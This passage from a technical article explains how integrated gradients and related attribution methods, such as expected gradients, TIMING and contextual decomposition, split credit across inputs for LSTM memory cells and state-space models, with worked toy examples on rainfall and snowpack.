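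| Rain on the day | Standardised value | Share with the zero baseline | Share with the dry baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15 mm | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the zero baseline, a dry day receives a negative attribution. That makes sense for explaining why the soil is drier than average, but it's a strange result for tracing where the water came from. The dry baseline gives the dry day no credit and the 3 mm day some.

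A negative share on a dry day correctly shows that the lack of rain lowered the cell's value. *Right on Time* (2024), which trains time-series models to avoid misleading inputs, says in its appendix that the sign flip from negative inputs is undesirable, so its version of integrated gradients uses only the input's magnitude. In the table above, this would change the dry day's share from −0.1 to +0.1, as if the lack of rain had raised the cell's value. The three shares would then add up to 0.5 instead of 0.3, so completeness would fail.

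A baseline with no rain can't explain the effect of a drought, because integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any input that equals its baseline. For example, a cell might rise on every dry day and fall when it rains. If the last 60 days were dry, they caused its high value, but their rainfall receives no attribution. Only the rainfall on earlier, wet days can receive any, for lowering the cell's value.

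### What each baseline is good for

| Baseline | Comparison | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in physical units | A state with every measurement at zero | Simple, and suitable when zero means absence | For weather, it means 0°C and no sunlight |
| Feature mean (zeros after standardising) | Average conditions on every day | Easy to compute and to reproduce | Removes the seasons, and average rain falls daily |
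| Quiet sequence | The same period without the events of interest | Gives credit to identifiable events | Someone must define "quiet" for every variable |
| Seasonal average | A normal year | Separates unusual weather from the usual cycle | Smooth, with no storms or dry spells |
| One real sequence | Another year or an earlier run | Realistic, with a concrete question | The result depends on that sequence's peculiarities |
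| Many real sequences | The average over a set of real cases | Less dependent on any one reference | Costs more, and the comparison is harder to picture |

Choosing a quiet sequence takes some thought because zero isn't a quiet value for every variable. For the snow cell in the river network, one could set precipitation to zero and keep the actual temperatures, sunshine and vapour pressure. Precipitation would then receive all the credit and temperature none, even though the cold determined whether the precipitation fell as snow. This baseline can show which storms built the snowpack, but not whether the network uses temperature.

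The feature-mean and seasonal-average baselines give very different attributions for the same cell. If a basin's average annual temperature is above freezing, the feature-mean baseline has no frost, so a cell that tracks snow should stay near its snow-free value, and the attributions explain the whole snowpack. The seasonal-average baseline has a cold winter with some precipitation every day, which builds a normal snowpack, so the attributions explain why this year's snowpack is larger or smaller than normal.

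The seasonal average baseline would also help explain the puzzling solar radiation result in the 2019 river study, because it compares a January day with a normal one. If sunny January days then had negative shares and dull ones had positive shares, the claim that sunshine removes snow would have much better support.

A real sequence can serve as the baseline when there is an obvious one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses an earlier run's inputs as the baseline for a later run in bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts. Similarly, to explain why a memory cell's value is higher this March than last March, we could use last winter's weather as the baseline.

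### Expected gradients

Every fixed baseline has a blind spot at its own value. Black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image, as Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out. Their solution, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from real data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

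Here $D$ is the set of reference sequences, and $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each draw takes one reference and one random point on the path from it to the actual input. One gradient per draw is enough, which avoids computing a full integral for every reference.

Lundstrom and colleagues note that the attributions sum to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(x')]$, so the number to report is the cell's average value over the reference sequences. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs* covers the same calculation under the name Gradient SHAP and cautions that, with a broad set of references, the attributions no longer explain the gap between two specific runs.

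For a linear cell, expected gradients gives the same result as using the feature mean as the baseline. The share of input $i$ is its weight times $x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]$. The two methods differ when the cell is nonlinear. Suppose a cell stores only the rain above 10 mm, and the references are four dry days and one day with 15 mm. Their mean is 3 mm, on which the cell stores nothing, so an actual day with 15 mm gets a share of 5 with the mean as the baseline. Expected gradients gives that day a share of 4, because it accounts for heavy rain sometimes being normal by subtracting the average of 1 that the cell stores over the five references.

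Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with ordinary integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, but the margins were small (3.73 against 3.67 on the first measure). The researchers report the difference as highly significant, but their test treats the 18 results as independent even though they come from one benchmark. Better evidence for real references may come from particular fields. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle-physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

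*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for weighting all references equally, even those irrelevant to the input. For a snow cell in January, 365-day windows that end in July are poor references. The simplest remedy is to draw only windows that end on the same calendar date in other years. These windows keep the seasons aligned and include real storms and dry spells, which the seasonal average lacks.

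References can also be too similar to the actual input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested SHAP, a related attribution method, and found that references drawn only from states close to the actual one gave a pattern much like the plain gradient's. Such references show how the network responds to small changes, so they bring back the problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve.

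### Interpolated sequences that never occur

Even with a sensible baseline, the path may pass through inputs that the network never saw in training. With the mean-rain baseline, a dry day has $3(1-\alpha)$ mm of rain at point $\alpha$ on the path. Halfway along, every dry day has 1.5 mm and a 15 mm storm has become 9 mm. Every day has some rain until the path reaches the actual input. The network's gradients for a year without dry days may be arbitrary, because training did not constrain them.

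A dry baseline avoids this problem because dry days stay dry and each storm stays on its original date as its rainfall increases from zero to the full amount. But rainfall can still be inconsistent with the other variables. For instance, a day can have the sunshine and humidity of a downpour but almost no rain.

The clearest recent study of these issues is *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026). It uses the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from 1963 that became the standard example of chaos. Plotted in three dimensions, the system's states trace two lobes. Small changes to the state have little effect within a lobe, but near the centre they can determine which lobe the system enters next. The researchers trained a feed-forward network to predict the three variables a short time ahead and applied several attribution methods to its output.

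With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the two lobes about equal attributions. With an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, the attributions were close to zero for states near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. The network and the method were the same in both cases, so an input can look important simply because it is far from the baseline.

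According to the study, a mean state may never occur in the real system, and the path between two real states can pass through impossible ones. For the Lorenz system in its original units, the all-zero state lies off the butterfly-shaped attractor. The recommendations are to choose baselines from realistic states, treat strongly correlated inputs as groups, and report the baseline with every attribution.

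The Lorenz study could test in part how much impossible states distort the attributions, because the gradients of the true equations are available. The researchers computed integrated gradients directly from those equations and compared them with the network's. Apart from one variant, integrated gradients and the other attribution methods gave attributions whose sizes had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching physical reference. That is reassuring, but the Lorenz system is about the easiest case possible, with three inputs and a very long training record. A river LSTM has 1,825 inputs, and its training years cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. The study describes the effect in realistic Earth-system models as unquantified.

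Agreement was also weakest inside the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Good forecasts on real sequences therefore do not guarantee that the gradients along a path are right.

### Changing only the latest step

One way to stay close to real data is to move fewer inputs. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a software library for explaining time-series models, introduced Temporal Integrated Gradients. It cuts the sequence after step $t$, keeps all earlier inputs at their actual values and moves only the input at step $t$. With a memory cell as the target, the formula is

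$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,k} = (x_{t,k} - x'_{t,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial c_t^{(j)}\big(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},\,x'_t + \alpha(x_t - x'_t)\big)}{\partial x_{t,k}}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions now measure how today's input changed the cell, given the actual past. Summed over the features $k$, they equal the cell's value minus the value it would have had if only today's input had been at its baseline, so completeness holds for this smaller change. Enguehard then sums the attributions over the features and normalises the result, but the normalised values no longer add up to a change in the target. For a memory cell, it's better to skip the normalisation.

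The library also has a tool called Time Forward Tunnel, which is easy to confuse with this method. Both cut the sequence at $t$ and keep only the attribution for the last step, but with integrated gradients, Time Forward Tunnel moves the whole sequence from the baseline, so the past also varies along the path.

*Time Interpret* reports no experimental results for Temporal Integrated Gradients, so the paper gives no evidence that it works better than ordinary integrated gradients.

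The method also can't trace a memory back to past inputs by itself. Applying it to the leaky cell at each of the four steps gives 10, 0, 0 and 2, the immediate effect of each input. These add up to 12, but the cell ends at 9.29 because some of the first input has leaked away. The method can show that a December storm raised the snow cell in December, but not how much of that effect is left in March.

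To find out, one can keep the cell at step $t$ as the target and interpolate the input at only one earlier step $s$, leaving all other inputs at their actual values. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) does the equivalent for language models, interpolating one word at a time because interpolating all the words at once can produce a sentence with a different meaning or none. For the leaky cell, interpolating one step at a time gives 7.29, 0, 0 and 2, as before.

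Each altered sequence is now a real year with one unusual day. However, the days' shares no longer have to sum to the cell's total change. Suppose a cell's value is $a \times b$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Moving one input at a time gives each a share of 1, for a total of 2, although the cell changed by only 1. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. Moving days separately also takes 365 paths instead of one for a year of daily weather.

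### Keeping random parts of the sequence

TIMING holds random parts of the actual sequence fixed and moves the rest along the path to the baseline, a compromise between moving every time step and moving only one. Jang and colleagues, who proposed it, object that the usual path scales all time steps down together. This preserves the relations between time steps, so the gradients can't capture the effect of breaking them, and the scaled inputs may also be far from the network's training data.

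A mask $M$ has the same shape as the input, with 1 for each value that moves and 0 for each value that stays. For one mask, the attribution is

$$A_{s,k}(M) = M_{s,k}\,(x_{s,k} - x'_{s,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x - (1-\alpha)\,M \odot (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{s,k}}\,d\alpha$$

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{s,k} = \mathbb{E}_M\big[A_{s,k}(M)\ \big|\ M_{s,k} = 1\big]$$

The second line averages over random masks, counting only those in which the given value changes. The paper uses a baseline of zero. In its main configuration, each mask keeps 50 randomly placed segments, each covering one variable for 10 to 48 consecutive steps. To save time, the method draws a new mask at every point on the path instead of computing a full integral for each mask.

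The attribution now measures how much an input contributes on average when different parts of its real context are present. Jang and colleagues prove that two properties of integrated gradients still hold. If the actual input and the baseline differ in a single value and produce different outputs, that value gets a nonzero attribution. And two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

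TIMING's attributions don't satisfy completeness. For any one mask, they sum to the change that mask produces, but TIMING averages each input over a different set of masks. In the $a \times b$ example, suppose each input moves with a probability of one half. When both move, $a$ gets 0.5, and when only $a$ moves, it gets 1. Both $a$ and $b$ therefore average 0.75, so the shares sum to 1.5 for a change of 1. TIMING can rank inputs, but we can't use it to say that a certain storm supplied 0.8 of a cell's value.

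### TIMING's results and its criticism of earlier tests

Researchers often test attributions by removing the highest-ranked inputs all at once and measuring how much the prediction changes. Jang and colleagues argue that this test is unfair to methods that assign signed attributions. Suppose a method finds the two most influential inputs, one of which raises the prediction by 0.3 while the other lowers it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. A worse method that picks two inputs worth +0.1 each changes the prediction by 0.2, so it scores higher.

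They demonstrate the bias on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records from which a network predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. When they removed the 10 percent of values with the largest integrated-gradients attributions, ignoring sign, 97.4 percent of predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs in the ranking, the figure fell to 85.5 percent. Lower is better on this test, so changing only the sorting order moved integrated gradients from apparently mediocre to better than three recent competing methods.

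Their alternative removes the inputs one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adds up the sizes of all the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the sequence without its top $k$ inputs, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. In the example above, the good method now scores 0.6 for each class and the worse one scores 0.2.

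On this measure with 50 removals, TIMING scored 0.366 on the intensive-care data, integrated gradients scored 0.342, and the best of the three competitors scored 0.204. Masking individual points instead of segments gave 0.350 to 0.354, so keeping whole segments explains part of TIMING's small gain over integrated gradients. Across six real data sets, with removed values set to zero, TIMING's advantage over the next-best method ranged from 1 percent on freezer power use to 110 percent on faults in simulated boilers.

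These results are relevant here because the main tests used a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They support integrated gradients more strongly than they support TIMING's changes to it. Setting removed values to zero favours methods with a zero baseline. When Jang and colleagues used average values instead, TIMING's lead over integrated gradients on the intensive-care data shrank from 9 to 3 percent.

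On synthetic data with known important inputs, TIMING had a recall score of 0.43, against 0.85 for its strongest rival. Jang and colleagues reply that a trained network may not use the inputs that generated the data. This is a fair point, but it leaves their own measure as the main evidence for TIMING.

### Using these variants on a memory cell

The methods of Enguehard and of Jang and colleagues were designed for a network's output, and neither paper applies them to an internal unit. The same mathematics applies to a cell if one replaces $F$ with the cell's value at step $t$ and cuts the sequence there. The step-wise removal test also applies, using the absolute change in the cell's value instead of the change in class probabilities.

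TIMING would need a different baseline and different segments for a river network. Its baseline should suit the question instead of always being zero, with the masks choosing which values move towards it. Each segment covers only one variable, so a mask could keep a storm's rain while moving that day's sunshine and temperature. Segments that cover all five measurements over the same consecutive days would keep the weather within them realistic. In some runs, the segments should also be longer than 48 steps, or the masks will rarely keep a whole winter in place.

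Ordinary integrated gradients should remain the main calculation for dividing up a cell's value, because neither variant preserves the full sum, but the variants are useful as checks. If a December storm dominates the ordinary attributions but has almost no effect when it alone changes in an otherwise real year, its attribution may come from unrealistic sequences on the path, or other storms may have had the same effect.

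### Running more than one baseline

No single baseline is correct for every purpose, so it's safest to use two or three that one could defend before seeing the results. For the snow cell, the procedure could look like this:

1. Write down the comparison, such as "more snow than in a normal winter".
2. Choose baselines that fit it, such as the seasonal average and a set of real winters. Add a dry winter with actual temperatures if the source of the snow also matters.
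3. Run the network on each baseline and record the cell's value. If the supposed snow cell is high after a winter without precipitation, either the baseline or the interpretation of the cell is wrong.
4. Compute the attributions with the same treatment of initial states and static inputs each time, and check the completeness gap.
5. Compare the conclusions instead of the raw numbers, since the totals will differ. Any later deletion test should state which values replace the removed inputs.
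6. Report every baseline, the cell's value on each, and the conclusions that changed.

In the climate study, for example, the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific stood out with both the 1850–1880 and the 2070–2100 baselines. The signs were reversed between the two, as they should be for a year warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. The finding that the network relies on these regions to judge global warming therefore holds for both baselines. Many regions in the deep tropics stood out only when the baseline was a planet at 0°C, so their apparent importance depends on that baseline.

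## How the straight path divides credit between writing and keeping a memory

A memory cell can still store information about December's snow in March only if some input wrote it and later inputs kept the forget gate from erasing it. Integrated gradients credits both the inputs that wrote the information and those that preserved it. The split depends partly on the method's axioms and partly on the gates' values on the baseline sequence.

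### What the axioms guarantee for a memory cell

In this literature, an axiom is a property that an attribution method should have for every function it explains. Four axioms matter most when $F$ is a memory cell. Completeness and linearity have already come up: completeness fixes the sum of the shares, and linearity lets us combine the shares of several cells. The other two are:

- Dummy: an input that can never change the cell gets a share of zero.
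- Symmetry: two inputs get equal shares if swapping them never changes the cell and they have the same actual and baseline values.

Integrated gradients satisfies all four for an internal unit, because the proofs only require $F$ to have a gradient along the path. But these guarantees apply to the cell's own function, not to the network's output.

Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. This is less useful for internal units than for outputs. Swapping cells 4 and 7 along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but "cell 4" now computes a different function and gets different attributions.

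### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy the axioms of completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method collects gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim relies on a theorem about cost sharing, in which shares are never negative. The theorem covers only routes on which each input moves towards its actual value without turning back. If shares can be negative, a route that doubles back also satisfies the axioms.

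Credit can go wrong on such a route. Suppose a toy cell's value is a write times a gate, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The route raises the write, raises the gate, lowers the write, lowers the gate, then raises the write again and finally the gate. The write gets a credit of −1 and the gate gets 2. These add up to the cell's final value of 1, but the negative credit makes no sense, because raising the write never lowers the cell's value.

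Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no input may get a negative share if moving the inputs from their baseline towards their actual values never lowers the function. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are path methods whose paths never move an input back towards its baseline, and averages of those methods.

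That still leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose the write is 4, the gate is 1, and both have a baseline of 0:

| Route from the baseline | Share of the write | Share of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opens first, then the write rises | 4 | 0 |
| Write rises first, then the gate opens | 0 | 4 |
| Both rise together | 2 | 2 |

All three routes satisfy the repaired set of axioms, so these axioms can't decide between writing and keeping.

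*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that several stronger sets of axioms do single out the straight path. One set requires symmetry and affine scale invariance, in addition to a single path that never doubles back. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its attribution.

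For the toy cell, these two axioms and completeness together imply the equal split. Symmetry doesn't apply directly, because the write is 4 and the gate is 1. But if we measure the write in units four times as large, it also becomes 1, and the cell becomes 4 × write × gate. The two inputs are now interchangeable, so each must get half of the 4. Any split other than 2–2 therefore requires giving up one of these axioms or choosing a different baseline.

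They also show that, among attribution methods for smooth functions of the kind an LSTM computes, only integrated gradients satisfies all four of completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if a function is everywhere at least as sensitive to one input as to another, the first input gets at least as much credit per unit of change.

Another set relies on proportionality, which requires each input's credit to be proportional to its size when only the sum of the inputs matters and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

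### Equal shares for writing and keeping

The equal split extends to longer memories. Suppose one input writes a value and $T-1$ later inputs each multiply it:

$$F = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T$$

With a baseline of zero, every input at point $\alpha$ on the path is $\alpha$ times its actual value. The gradient for input $i$ is the product of the other $T-1$ inputs, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{T-1} \prod_{j \neq i} x_j \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\, x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T$$

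Each input gets $1/T$ of the cell's value, whether it wrote the content or kept it. If the memory lasts for 100 steps including the write, the writing input gets 1 percent. The sizes of the inputs make no difference.

The choice of baseline determines how credit is divided between the write and the gate. If the write is 4, the gate is 1, and both are 0 on the baseline, each gets a credit of 2. If the gate is already open on the baseline, its value stays at 1 along the whole path, so the write gets 4 and the gate gets 0. If the baseline already contains the write and only the gate is closed, the gate gets all 4. All three results correctly describe how the cell differs from the chosen baseline.

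An input that controls several gates gets a share of the credit for each one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that when an input appears as a power in a product, its share is proportional to the exponent. In their example, one input is raised to the power of 100 and multiplied by another, and the first gets 100/101 of the credit. The Shapley value, a related method that averages over all orders of changing the inputs, would give each input half. Under integrated gradients, a static input that controls a recurrent network's forget gate at every step could likewise dominate the attributions.

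### A memory kept for 50 steps

Real gates aren't proportional to their inputs, so the split is usually unequal. In a more realistic toy case, the first input writes $w$ to a cell, and each of the next 50 inputs sets a forget gate to $\sigma(5x)$. All 50 inputs equal 1, so each gate is 0.993, and the cell ends at

$$w \times \sigma(5)^{50} \approx 0.71\,w$$

The baseline is zero for every input. At point $\alpha$ on the path, the gates are $\sigma(5\alpha)$, so the writing input's share is

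$$w \int_0^1 \sigma(5\alpha)^{50}\, d\alpha \approx 0.17\,w$$

This is only 23 percent of the cell's final value. The 50 keeping inputs share the other 0.55$w$, about 0.011$w$ each. The table shows why the writing input gets so little:

| $\alpha$ | Forget gate | Fraction of a write that survives 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.777 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.02 |
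| 0.75 | 0.977 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.71 |

Over the first half of the path, the gates are too closed for the cell to retain anything, so the gradient with respect to the writing input is almost zero. That input's share of the credit is $w$ times the average of the last column over the whole path.

The writing input also gets a smaller share of the credit the longer the cell keeps the memory. With the same gates, it gets credit for 48 percent of the cell's value after 10 keeping steps and 6 percent after 365.

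This is a fair explanation of why the cell holds 0.71$w$ instead of nothing. Without the 50 keeping inputs, every gate would drop to 0.5 and the memory would disappear. For example, if cold days keep a snow cell's forget gate open through January, they are part of the reason the cell still has a high value in March, and an attribution that credited only December's storms would leave them out.

The straight path's division of credit misleads anyone who wants to know where the cell's content came from. Someone who adds up the credit by month could conclude that most of the content arrived in January, although nothing was written then. A plot of individual days would be less misleading, because the writing input's bar would be about 15 times as tall as any other.

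A keeping input's share is proportional to $w$, so it's negative if the stored value is negative. Lakretz and colleagues' language model, for example, stores a singular subject as a negative cell value. Later words that hold the forget gate open could then get negative shares, even though they preserve the memory.

The split depends heavily on how open the forget gate is without any input. If a bias of 5 holds the gate at 0.993 on the baseline, the same keeping inputs raise it only slightly, to almost 1, and the writing input gets 94 percent of the cell's final value instead of 23 percent. The forget gates on the baseline run are therefore worth checking before interpreting the attributions. If they are mostly closed there and open on the actual sequence, much of the credit will go to keeping.

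Small changes in the input can also shift the credit. In the original example without a bias, lowering the keeping inputs from 1 to 0.9 reduces the cell's value by 19 percent but the writing input's share by 32 percent. Lundstrom and colleagues studied this sensitivity in general. In networks with sharp corners, such as those that use ReLU, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions. For functions whose gradient changes smoothly, they proved an upper limit on how fast the attributions can change. An LSTM's memory cell has a smoothly changing gradient, so this limit applies, but it is higher when the gradient is large or changes quickly, as it can with sharp gates.

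### Holding the gates at their actual values

To trace where a cell's content came from, one can treat the gates as fixed numbers and follow only what was written. Each step's credit is then the amount written at that step times all the later forget gates, which is its term in the expanded cell equation. In the 50-gate example, the writing step gets the full 0.71$w$ and the keeping steps get nothing. The credits add up to the cell's whole value rather than its difference from a baseline, so content that the bias terms write at each step counts as that step's contribution.

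This sum ignores the inputs' effect on the gates and the earlier inputs' effect on each candidate. Integrated gradients can at least trace the candidates back to the inputs. To do this, one runs the network on the actual sequence, saves all its gate values, and reuses them for every sequence on the path. The resulting attributions measure the inputs' effect through the candidates alone, and they sum to the change in the fixed-gate cell's value along the path.

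Blocking the gradients through the gates isn't enough, because the gates' values would still change along the path. In the 50-gate example, the writing input would still get 0.17$w$ and the keeping inputs would get zero, leaving 0.55$w$ unexplained.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) derives the same product of forget gates from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a network's output score back through the layers using rules that preserve the total. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the "signal-take-all" rule gives the signal all the credit. The argument for this rule is that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

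The researchers compared this rule with others on LSTMs with one memory cell that had learned to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. In the subtraction task, the correlation between a number's credit and its value should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

| Rule for gate × signal | First number | Second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
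| Half each | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |

The half-each rule resembles the equal split from a zero baseline, but it divides every product separately instead of averaging gradients along a path. Its failure therefore doesn't show how integrated gradients would perform, and the study didn't include them. The signal-take-all results also got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. The researchers suspect that those networks also used their gates to store the numbers, in which case giving gates no credit is wrong.

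Their next experiment shows such a case, using a simple game in which the coins an agent collects are worth nothing until it picks up a moneybag. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes an LSTM that learned to predict the final reward by counting coins, with the moneybag opening the counter's input gate. The signal-take-all rule gave the moneybag no credit, while rules that passed some credit through the gate did detect it. A fixed-gate attribution also misses any event that matters only because it opens or closes a gate.

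Computing both versions therefore makes sense when the difference between writing and keeping matters. In the 50-gate example, letting the gates vary moves 0.55$w$ of the credit from the writing input to the keeping inputs. Unlike the influence paths described earlier, this comparison doesn't require listing every route through the network.

### Other ways to decompose an LSTM

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, use a fixed-gate sum to explain text classifiers. They write the hidden state as

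$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction kept from the previous step and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the new evidence. A word's contribution is its new evidence times all later values of $\alpha$. For a phrase, they add up the contributions of its words, allowing for forgetting within the phrase.

The formula is exact for a GRU, where $\alpha_t$ is the update gate. It's only approximate for an LSTM's hidden state, because Du and colleagues replace the cell state with $h_t / o_t$, ignoring the tanh. When the cell holds 3, $h_t / o_t$ is 0.995, about a third of the true value. The formula is also exact for the memory cell, with the forget gate as $\alpha_t$, so the approximation is unnecessary when the cell is the target.

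A simpler method, which credits each word with the change in the hidden state at its step, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, fails because it assumes that everything stored before that step survives. In the 50-gate example, it would give the writing input the full $w$ and the keeping inputs a total of −0.29$w$, the sum of the small losses at each step.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, take a different approach called contextual decomposition. For a chosen phrase, they split the cell state into two parts:

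$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The first part, $\beta_t^c$, comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t^c$ includes everything that involves other words. To compute them, Murdoch and colleagues also split each forget gate, input gate and candidate into a sum of contributions from the current word, the phrase's earlier effect, the context and the bias. Multiplying these sums gives many products. A product belongs to $\beta$ if its factors come only from the phrase or, in most cases, the bias, and to $\gamma$ if it combines a phrase term with a context term. They left the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve the results.

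If the phrase writes something to memory and a word outside the phrase keeps it there, that part of the memory counts as an interaction. In the 50-gate example, if the phrase is only the writing input, then only the gate's resting value of 0.5 counts towards the phrase at each step, and almost nothing remains in $\beta$ after 50 steps. If the phrase includes all 51 inputs, $\beta$ contains the whole 0.71$w$.

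The methods give very different answers for the same cell:

| Method | Writing input | 50 keeping inputs together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.17$w$ | 0.55$w$ | not separated |
| Integrated gradients, gates open on the baseline | 0.71$w$ | 0 | not separated |
| Fixed gates | 0.71$w$ | 0 | not separated |
| Change at each step | $w$ | −0.29$w$ | not separated |
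| Contextual decomposition, one input at a time | about 0 | 0 | 0.71$w$ |

Murdoch and colleagues compared their method, contextual decomposition, with integrated gradients on the outputs of sentiment classifiers. On movie reviews, they correlated each method's scores for single words with the coefficients of a simpler linear model. The correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients, and at most 0.51 for the other methods.

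The difference was clearer for phrases. In "used to be my favorite", only contextual decomposition gave "favorite" a positive score. The researchers count the other methods' neutral or negative scores as errors. That is reasonable if the score should describe the word by itself, but a word's contribution to a prediction can legitimately depend on its context. Contextual decomposition also failed the subtraction test in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.50 when the correct values were 1 and −1.

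### The same expansion in state-space models

Mamba, a widely used state-space model, updates its state by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and computes $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input to the layer. Starting from a state of zero, the state expands into

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} A_r\Big) B_s x_s$$

This has the same form as the LSTM's sum of writes. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats such expansions as hidden attention matrices, which show how strongly each past input influences each later output of a layer. The expansion is cleaner than an LSTM's because $B_s$ and $x_s$ don't depend on the layer's own previous state. But an input still gets no credit for its effect on $A_r$, which determines how much older content the layer keeps.

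In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) hold the gates fixed across whole Mamba networks. They show that gradient-times-input scores don't add up to the output, partly because $A_t$, $B_t$ and the output matrix $C_t$ depend on the input. Treating these three as constants removes the extra term that this dependence creates and restores the sum. That term contains the inputs' effect on the gates, so removing it is also a decision not to credit the inputs for that effect.

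MambaLRP handles another gate differently. Each Mamba block multiplies the state-space layer's output by a separate gate that also depends on the input. Gradient times input counts this product twice, once for each factor, so MambaLRP halves the result. Keeping both factors worked better in the paper's tests than treating one as constant. MambaLRP thus gives credit for letting the result through after the state-space layer, but none for keeping a memory inside the state.

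In their experiments, MambaLRP explained the networks' outputs better than integrated gradients did. They didn't use individual state entries as targets.

In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ranked video tokens to choose about 75 percent to discard in a model with both Mamba and attention layers. Ranking tokens by their full weight in the expansion, including the product of decay factors, lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 points, because early tokens had almost no weight in some layers. When they left out the decay and ranked tokens only by how well their content matched the question, average accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points, and in one configuration it didn't fall.

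The weights without decay estimate which tokens are relevant to the question, including tokens that a particular layer has mostly forgotten. An attribution that explains what a recurrent state contains at step $t$ has to include the decay.

### RUDDER's LSTM without forgetting

Another solution is to design the network so that later inputs can't erase a memory. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, did this for reinforcement learning, where an agent may receive a reward long after the action that earned it. They trained an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, then divided the prediction among the individual steps. Their appendix describes a special LSTM for doing this with integrated gradients:

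$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = a \tanh(c_t)$$

where $a$ is a constant. The forget and output gates are fixed at 1. The candidate $g_t$ depends only on the current input, while the input gate $i_t$ depends only on the network's previous outputs.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues give two reasons for fixing the gates. First, with the forget gate at 1, a write counts equally whether it happened at the first step or the last. Second, forget and output gates can make the function highly nonlinear, because they can change the effect of an input long after the network has read it. Removing these gates also solves the problem in the 50-gate example, because the cell would hold $w$ without any keeping inputs to share the credit.

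Some credit still goes to gates. An earlier input can affect the input gate through the hidden state and so determine whether a later input is written to the cell. This is useful in the moneybag game, where the LSTM had no forget or output gates but still needed its input gate to ignore coins until they started to count.

The drawback is a less flexible memory. The cell can lower its value only by writing a negative amount, so it has no simple way to reset. A snow cell would have to subtract the right amount during the melt, even though its candidate depends only on that day's weather.

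Small writes can build up over a long sequence too, a problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the drift effect. They counter it with a bias of −1 to −5 on the input gate. If the candidate is always 0.1 and nothing else affects the gate, a bias of −1 lets the cell drift to 9.8 over 365 steps, while a bias of −5 limits it to 0.24. But a strong negative bias also makes it harder to write important inputs to the cell.

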